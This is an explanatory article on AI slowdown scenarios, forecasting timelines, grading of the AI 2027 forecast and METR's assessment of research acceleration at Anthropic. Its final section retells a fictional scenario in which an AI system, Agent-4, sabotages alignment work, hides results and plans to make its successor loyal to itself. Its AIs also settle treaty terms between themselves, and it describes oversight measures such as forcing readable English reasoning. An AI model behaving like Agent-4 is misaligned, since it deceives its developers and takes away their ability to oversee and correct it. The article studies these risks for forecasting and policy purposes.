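# AI slowdown scenarios if capability progress is slower than expected

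## What a slowdown scenario is, and how AI progress can be slower than forecast

A slowdown scenario describes, step by step, how governments or companies might come to limit the pace of AI development and what would follow. Most are based on the expectation that AI will soon do AI research by itself, that progress will then accelerate, and that people will have too little time to make the resulting systems safe unless someone slows development. If an author is wrong about when this will happen or how fast, the limits they propose may start too early or lose their effect before they are needed.

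One of the most detailed of these accounts is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI back, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

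The same deal could be signed in a world where superintelligence would not arrive before 2045 even without an agreement. Around 2030, two governments would accept inspectors in their data centres and agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities that neither could have reached for many years. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that such a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two because arms-control agreements tend to fall apart. The agreement would therefore be near the end of its expected life just as the danger arrived. Alexander concedes that the case for the plan falls away if AI is heading only for some useful novelties in the 2040s, and a reader of the blog objected that a slowdown would then merely postpone them. The 2045 case is more awkward because superintelligence would still be dangerous, but the deal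 would have begun too early.

### Milestones, timelines and takeoff

Forecasters divide progress toward superintelligence into milestones, most of which concern AI research. The first is the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding even if the alternative were dismissing its human software engineers. Research also requires choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, a skill forecasters call research taste. An AI with both skills is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Next comes AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. The last milestone is superintelligence. The AI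 Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation of progress through these stages, defines it as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that takeoff gets far less attention than timelines, although it is at least as important to forecast.

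The two depend on different things. A timeline depends on how much research, and how much computing power (compute, for short), it takes to automate AI research. The length of a takeoff depends on whether each improvement then makes the next one quicker. The AI Futures Model expresses this with a ratio, b. Take the time in which AI's boost to the speed of research doubles, and divide it by the time the previous doubling took. With b below 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If the first takes a time T, all of them together take

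T + bT + b²T + … = T / (1 − b),

so that with b = 0.7 and a first doubling of six months, the whole endless series would fit into twenty months, if no limit intervened. With b above 1 the sum has no bound, and progress drags unless something else, such as more compute, pushes it along. In the model's median case of December 2025, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last when better research taste was the only source of improvement. In 38 percent of the simulations the doublings came faster.

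A forecaster can move the predicted start of an AI takeoff by two decades without directly changing its predicted speed. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, notes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter governs whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Once the automated coder exists, that length no longer directly affects the model's results.

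In the model, late starts tend to go with slow takeoffs. The value of b was below about 0.7 in 17 percent of all simulations, and in 35 percent of those that reached superhuman coding in 2027. One reason is that where research responds well to automation, it does so both before and after that milestone. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives another reason. AI can improve software, chip designs and chip production. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the fast ones first, so a late intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on the slow ones.

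Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suspects the opposite. He wrote alongside the model that on a long timeline, vast amounts of compute will have accumulated, and the first methods to cross the threshold will use it inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvement. Either view could be right, depending on why automation came late and not just how late it came. If every step was hard, the later steps will probably be hard too. But the takeoff could be very short if chips accumulated while one idea was missing.

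### The slow path and the deliberate slowdown

A deliberate slowdown is a limit on the pace of AI development chosen by a company, a government or several states by agreement. On the slow path, AI capabilities advance more slowly than forecast without anyone having chosen it. Both delay the milestones and may look alike from outside, but they end differently. The parties to a chosen limit can lift or break it at any time and continue with whatever they have accumulated, whereas no one can remove a technical obstacle just by deciding to. A chosen limit also needs verification, so that each party can check that the others comply. The slow path doesn't, because a missing idea slows all laboratories, whether or not they are honest.

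A scenario can combine the slow path with a chosen limit. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) imagines a trade war and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, during which engineers wreck the island's major chip factory and leave the world short of AI chips for about half a decade. This is the slow path, because nobody in the story sets out to slow AI. The American president then adds a chosen limit by rationing the leading AI company's chips. Kokotajlo's main complaint was that the story ends in 2027, with AI delayed and no account of 2028 or 2029. The complaint is fair, because a delay leaves open when the milestones arrive and in what conditions.

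As of December 2026, leading forecasters do not expect slow progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even, and adds that a plan is not good if it fails when things take longer and has no fallback.

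Governments already include slower AI progress in their scenarios. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five scenarios on three trajectories, and the slowed trajectory includes a scenario called "Slow Burn". *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four ways AI might advance or slow down by 2030.

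### Four causes of a slow path

Compute, or the money that buys it, may grow more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would follow. Their yardstick is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model compute acts twice: it trains larger systems, and it pays for the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. The result is a simple proportion,

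growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

with c a constant. If compute growth halves, the horizon takes fourteen months to double instead of seven. The three authors then put in OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because a more distant milestone has more of its road in the slow period.

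The evidence for a constant c is modest. Whitfill and his co-authors tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found roughly the straight line they expected, but they do not consider the result decisive. They also assume there will be no explosion driven by software alone. Events in 2026 have cast some doubt on that assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress at the AI company Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, while growth in its training compute has not sped up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, the proportion may still hold.

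If slower growth in compute causes the slowdown, little builds up that could later produce a sudden jump in capabilities. The stock of chips still grows, but more slowly, and algorithmic progress slows with it. A jump would require a large increase in investment or chip supply, and chip factories take years to build.

Current methods might also stop producing gains until someone has a new idea. In the plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a "data wall" limits progress, and agents learn to game the automatic checks on their work instead of learning to do the work well. Kokotajlo was generally skeptical of such walls but found two limits plausible: AI learns little from experience once it is in use, and it needs far more data than people do. He was not sure that either limit has to be overcome before research can be automated.

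A sudden jump in capabilities is most likely when software progress stops for lack of an idea while compute keeps accumulating. Developers can then use this accumulated compute, called a compute overhang, all at once when development resumes. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect for a deal that stops software progress but lets chip production continue, and the same arithmetic applies here. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would then make it 25 times as fast, shortening a one-year explosion to about two weeks. A ten-thousandfold increase would make it about 600 times as fast, shortening it to less than a day. The exact figure deserves little trust when a rule of thumb is extended over four powers of ten, but it is easier to believe that a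 larger overhang would make the explosion faster.

An overhang builds up only if investors keep buying chips through the stall, and they may not. In the Centre's scenario, American investment stalls as well, and smaller, cheaper models spread. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Yitz's story, similarly expected that if reliable agents failed to appear, single training systems would reach about $100 billion and then grow only as fast as chips improved. A shortage of ideas can thus reduce investment, which makes the eventual jump smaller. Whether or not investment continues, the leading developer or country's lead over its rivals shrinks while it is stalled. Forethought expects that the United States would probably still be ahead if AI research became fully automated in 2035, but about level with China if that happened in 2045.

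AI could also automate research without the gains compounding. Davidson, of Forethought, breaks the feedback loop into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour; that labour, along with compute for experiments, adds to the total research effort; and the effort produces more capable AI. An intelligence explosion requires a loop strong enough to accelerate even with compute fixed, and one weak stage can prevent that. Davidson thinks the 2026 evidence makes the first stage look much stronger than before but the second only slightly stronger, because compute may still become the bottleneck. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the outcome "could still go either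 way".

Tadepalli suggests the break could come later, between the superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI. That step may need data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings cover only AI research, so they don't settle whether it does. Even if progress never compounds, Davidson expects automated research to make it much faster than today, so it would be slow only compared with an explosion. An explosion could also still happen later. In some runs of the AI Futures Model, it fizzles out and superintelligence is delayed until more compute is available, but compute keeps growing in the meantime.

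Slow adoption fits the definition of the slow path only indirectly, because capabilities may advance as forecast while their effects lag. *AI Scenarios 2030* treats adoption as a separate uncertainty, covering how widely people will use AI and how much autonomy they will grant it. Slow adoption can slow capabilities by reducing revenue, since companies that earn less have less to spend on chips. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said that he would take a doubling of AI revenue or less during 2026 as evidence for longer timelines, and a quadrupling or more as evidence for shorter ones. If revenue does not hold capabilities back, they keep growing, and so does the gap between what AI can do and what organisations let it do. AI companies can also automate their own research without waiting for customers, so a takeoff could begin on schedule even if most offices had hardly changed.

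| Cause of the slow path | What keeps growing meanwhile | Is a sudden jump still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or money grows more slowly | Chips and algorithms, both at a reduced rate; rivals may close in on the leader | Unlikely, unless funding or chip supply recovers sharply |
| Present methods stall until a new idea comes | Chips, if investors keep buying; published algorithms; the number of capable rivals | Yes, and a larger one the more chips have piled up |
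| AI automates research but progress does not compound | Chips, algorithms, AI research labour, the number of capable rivals | Yes, if more compute or new data removes the bottleneck |
| Capabilities advance but adoption is slow | Chips, algorithms and rivals, plus capability that nobody uses | Yes: takeoff need not wait for adoption, and effects can arrive in a rush |

### What depends on the cause

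A long stall gives diplomats years in which to negotiate, and the same years may build the overhang that makes a broken agreement more dangerous. Slower progress therefore does not simply make a slowdown scenario easier or harder to carry out. Forecasts and scenarios bear on the problem, and so do past weapons agreements, a formal model of racing, the contest with Japan over AI in the 1980s and American controls on chip exports. Four questions can be put to all of them:

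- **Timing of arms control.** When could states reach an agreement on AI, and would it still be in force when the danger came?
- **Incentive to race.** How hard would companies and countries compete if the prize were further off, or if a lead of a few months decided less?
- **Time for safety research.** How many years would researchers gain, and would they have systems to study in those years that resemble the dangerous ones?
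- **Planning.** Which triggers, meaning observable events or measurements fixed in advance, should make a plan change course, and what should its authors do if rapid progress never comes?

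## The AI 2027 forecast: behind schedule in 2025, ahead of it in late 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the AI Futures Project's best-known work. The forecast follows a fictional leading AI company, OpenBrain, up to the end of 2027. The company's coding agents improve until they can do all of its programming, and AI goes on to reach superintelligence in 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which development slows. The forecast includes many figures that readers could soon check against events, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and amounts of compute.

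The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave a milestone a 50 percent chance, were later. The two differ because the probability of a late arrival is spread over decades, so 2027 can be the most likely single year even if more than half of the probability falls after it. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the authors on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of possible futures. The authors therefore expected events to move somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

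### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo has given his median forecast many times, but not always for the same milestone. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, which his group now equates with TED-AI.

| When Kokotajlo gave it | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
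| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project has published the reasons for many of these changes. Kokotajlo changed his forecast early in 2025 because he accepted an argument about the gap between scoring well on benchmarks and doing real work. He suspected that disappointing returns from training larger models had also influenced him. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI further, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November. His reasons included corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

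Other forecasters also lengthened their timelines that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) attributes the change to the absence of unusually fast progress in 2025, which had seemed quite plausible beforehand. Full automation of AI research before 2028 now appeared to require a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend.

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it had fully automated coding. Eleven months later, this estimate looked the most clearly wrong.

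In January 2026, newspapers reported the new model as a postponement, the Guardian under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that several articles had implied a confidence in 2027 that the authors never had. Journalists had also compared the old modal year with new medians, or with the new model's output when every parameter was set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of all its simulations. Some had mistaken the default date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's parameters. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median had become about two and a half years later in nine months.

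*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because of new measurements of METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo now thought was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he reduced the requirement to one-year tasks. At a steady doubling every four months, cutting the required task length to a third brings the date forward by about six months, so a fair part of the shift came from a change in his judgement about what automation requires.

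Opinion outside the group was just as unsettled. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and changed his mind within two months. The programme's host recorded a video explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened, but many of those timelines were shortening again by the time he released it.

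By August the group preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In their simplest version, Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the automated coder arrived. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 4 and doubling every three and a half months would bring the date forward by about a year.

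The August update also changed what the dates mean. The forecasters had never settled whether they were predicting when a milestone would arrive or when it would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They chose the second, so their later forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown and are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

### How the authors graded their own scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 meant that reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast. Averaging over categories of prediction, they got between 58 and 66 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on the method, and settled on roughly 65 percent. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. They considered this a worse indicator,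 but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the averaging method.

The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI fixes bugs in real software, the scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had valuations that high in June. METR's time horizon grew at 66 percent of the pace of the curve the authors published in 2025, but that curve contained an error. Compared with a trajectory their model actually produced, the pace was 104 percent.

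AI's contribution to research also lagged behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

A pace converts into a date by division:

months after publication in reality = months after publication in the scenario ÷ pace.

The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027, and reaches superintelligence at about 33 months. At 0.65 times that pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff lasts about a year and a half instead of one year. These dates match Lifland and Kokotajlo's own range of late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, their model's range moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

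This rule applies a shortfall from 2025, when AI did little of the research, to a later period when AI would do most of it. Progress could be slow in the first period for reasons that disappear in the second. AI could also keep to schedule on benchmarks and then fail to accelerate its own development.

In July Lifland and colleagues added a note that the pace was more like 75 percent, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Dividing by 75 percent gives a takeoff from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. New data accounted for some of the increase, but Lifland and colleagues had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. SWE-bench had been one of the worst misses, so removing it would raise the average even without new data. How much of the revision came from each cause is unclear.

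The scenario also contained errors that an average doesn't show. It has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened as far as the authors could tell. But they found the scenario's gap between the leading American and Chinese models about right. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

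### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence that most influenced the authors came from inside Anthropic, where METR had a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

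The public part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it include systems that Anthropic never released. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

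METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which would make any later rise look larger.

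Most of the METR team concluded, from this and from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmarks need tasks whose results someone can grade, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that programming an experiment no longer took a day or two, while another said hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at about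 twelve times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the evidence it had seen but could not describe. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, both of which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will last.

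In August, Brinsa reports, Anthropic had told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the less cautious private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered more than two plausible. The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

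### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. Assuming training compute does not speed up, software must advance two and a half times as fast if it normally supplies two thirds of the growth, and three times as fast if it supplies half. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

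Software progress in turn requires both labour and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

With experimental compute on its old trend, speeding up software progress by a factor of s then requires s² times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra puts s between 2 and 3, which means 4 to 9 times the labour. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up of researchers, close to what the Slack polls suggested. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

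This was well outside what informed forecasters had expected. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimates that engineers worked 1.6 times as fast with AI but that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, for much the same reasons as in Cotra's calculation. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who models such effects at Redwood Research, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

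METR's figures imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since four fifths of a 90 percent acceleration is a little over 70 percent. The AI Futures Project's model had also given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even under Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the set. Lifland and colleagues, who had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier, now estimate that progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

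The forecasters used several methods to re-estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The forecasters also reran their old model and kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

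The February date deserves the least weight. The model gave the observed result odds of less than one in twenty-five, so its structure may be wrong. If it is, the few simulations that match the result are a poor guide to what happens next. The filter also treats 1.7 as established, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 from all causes. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. Their broader claim, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, has better support because most of the simpler extrapolations also point to that year. However, these extrapolations share much of their evidence, and nearly all of it comes from one company.

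### The case for a slower path

Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later doubted the conclusions others drew from them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more experimental compute. A model by Greenblatt implies that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no change in AI's contribution.

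Tadepalli also thinks the reported labour speed-ups are implausible. Under the same assumptions, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep current AI rather than go back to an older model, GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that these answers correspond to a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12 percent faster.

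If the two effects simply multiply, progress is about 1.4 times as fast. That equals METR's figure for all developers together and is well below its figure of 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up from AI was probably larger than the OpenAI answers suggest, so 1.4 is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. The objection matters more for the future than for the past year, because a company cannot keep moving chips from other uses to experiments for long. An acceleration that depended on moving chips would level off once the spare ones ran out, unless the company could buy more.

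Doing tasks faster may not speed up progress by the same amount. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, and as Brinsa notes, ten quick experiments may yield nothing worth keeping. Cotra's calculation already allows for this by treating labour and compute as equal inputs. But if compute is harder to replace with labour than the square-root formula assumes, even a very large speed-up of the staff would speed up progress only a little.

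According to Davidson, the METR result counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it does not test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Researchers may also see the value of some algorithms only in much larger training runs, so software progress might have to wait for the hardware. METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight covers only the next twelve months, and METR was not confident of it.

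Davidson argues that sceptics who accept that progress doubled but deny that AI supplied much extra labour have to explain the doubling in another way. One possibility is that a given amount of research now yields more progress than it used to, which would itself make an intelligence explosion more likely. Tadepalli's answer avoids this problem because Davidson makes an exception for unusually fast growth in other inputs, such as experimental compute. Anthropic could settle whether such growth occurred by publishing the figures.

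Google DeepMind's recovery offers some evidence from outside Anthropic. Tadepalli had stopped expecting the company to compete for the lead, reasoning that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its Gemini 4 models then caught up on public benchmarks, although its results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like those METR described at Anthropic. This suggests that AI's help with research does not yet determine which company leads. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, since DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind its competitors'.

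These arguments concern whether AI research will keep accelerating and whether superhuman AI research would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every other field. None of them predicts slow progress in the ordinary sense. Tadepalli points out that METR has no evidence on the second question. In August 2026, at least one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, still considered the slow path a substantial possibility. Halstead gave the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, leaving a 20 percent chance that it would take longer. Three months later, Halstead joined the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

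### What a year of data can establish about pace

A year is long enough to detect a change in the rate of AI progress, but often too short to tell whether the change is one-time or ongoing. Suppose the rate doubled in late 2025. If a single improvement in methods caused this, the rate would stay at twice its earlier level, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, it would keep rising to three or four times that level. The first year's scores could look much the same in both cases, especially when the confidence interval for the speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate.

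AI progress seems to have gone through a one-time speed-up quite recently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also show an acceleration, apparently from the same cause. Progress then stayed steady enough for METR to use almost the same period as its baseline. The acceleration METR found in 2026 is more impressive because that baseline was already fast by historical standards. But the earlier speed-up also shows that the rate of progress can nearly double without leading to an explosion.

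A total can also grow faster than before even if none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total. Under the test that Kokotajlo set at the end of 2025, eightfold growth counts as evidence for shorter timelines, but much of the acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share of the market.

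Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on which models an observer can see. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that capabilities jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models ruled that out. A government that relied on public benchmarks could believe progress was still slow for months after it had sped up inside a company, and a policy trigger tied to those benchmarks would activate late.

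The data so far rule out a general stall in AI capabilities during 2026 and make it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing to AI research. They cannot show how long a takeoff would last, because none has begun. The next twelve months should be more informative, because the two explanations of the doubling imply increasingly different rates of progress. If AI does a much larger share of Anthropic's research by late 2027 but the company's scores are still rising at only about twice the old rate, compounding will look much less likely.

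## AI 2027's slowdown ending at a slower pace: time for safety research

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up a two-month lead over its Chinese rival to make its AI safer. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people might muddle through and stay in control, but do not recommend it as a plan. If AI progressed at half the speed, OpenBrain might have twice as long for safety research, or it might have the same amount of time but slower researchers.

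### From the vote to the treaty

The two endings split in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it do most of the company's work. The safety team suspects Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. One clue is that it does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its internal computations, which suggests it may have been sabotaging the work. All the evidence is circumstantial. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The main argument against slowing down is that the Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

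OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. Several dozen outside researchers then ask isolated copies the same questions and get contradictory answers. They conclude that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the inside of a neural network, has hidden the results, and plans to use them to make the next system loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

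The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in written English. Its designers start from the older Agent-2 and remove the internal memory that people cannot read. They also add programs that reword its notes, which makes it hard for Safer-1 to hide messages in the phrasing. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. It is also weaker than Agent-4, speeding up AI research 20-fold rather than 70-fold.

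DeepCent keeps developing its AI in the meantime. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By December the two companies' systems are about equally capable. China fears that the extra compute will make OpenBrain impossible to catch, and it wants both countries to slow down. Neither government trusts the other to comply, and the talks end without an agreement.

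In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October. Researchers found the training method by trying many variants and reading each model's reasoning to see which goals it had learned. Extra compute then gives OpenBrain a small lead again. Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April, and AI writes most of its safety case, the written argument that it is safe. Some staff beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. In July, too late to delay superintelligence, the United States and China agree to a treaty whose real terms their AIs have settled between themselves.

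### The same events at half the pace

Progress at half the pace of AI 2027 would be somewhat slower than the 65 percent its authors measured for 2025. Each event would come twice as many months after the scenario's publication in April 2025.

| Step | In the scenario | At half the pace | How the length of the US lead matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes to slow down | October 2027 | April 2030 | A longer lead weakens the main argument against slowing |
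| President pools US compute | November 2027 | June 2030 | With a longer lead, OpenBrain might not need the extra chips |
| Talks with China fail | December 2027 | August 2030 | The lead has gone, and only the compute advantage remains |
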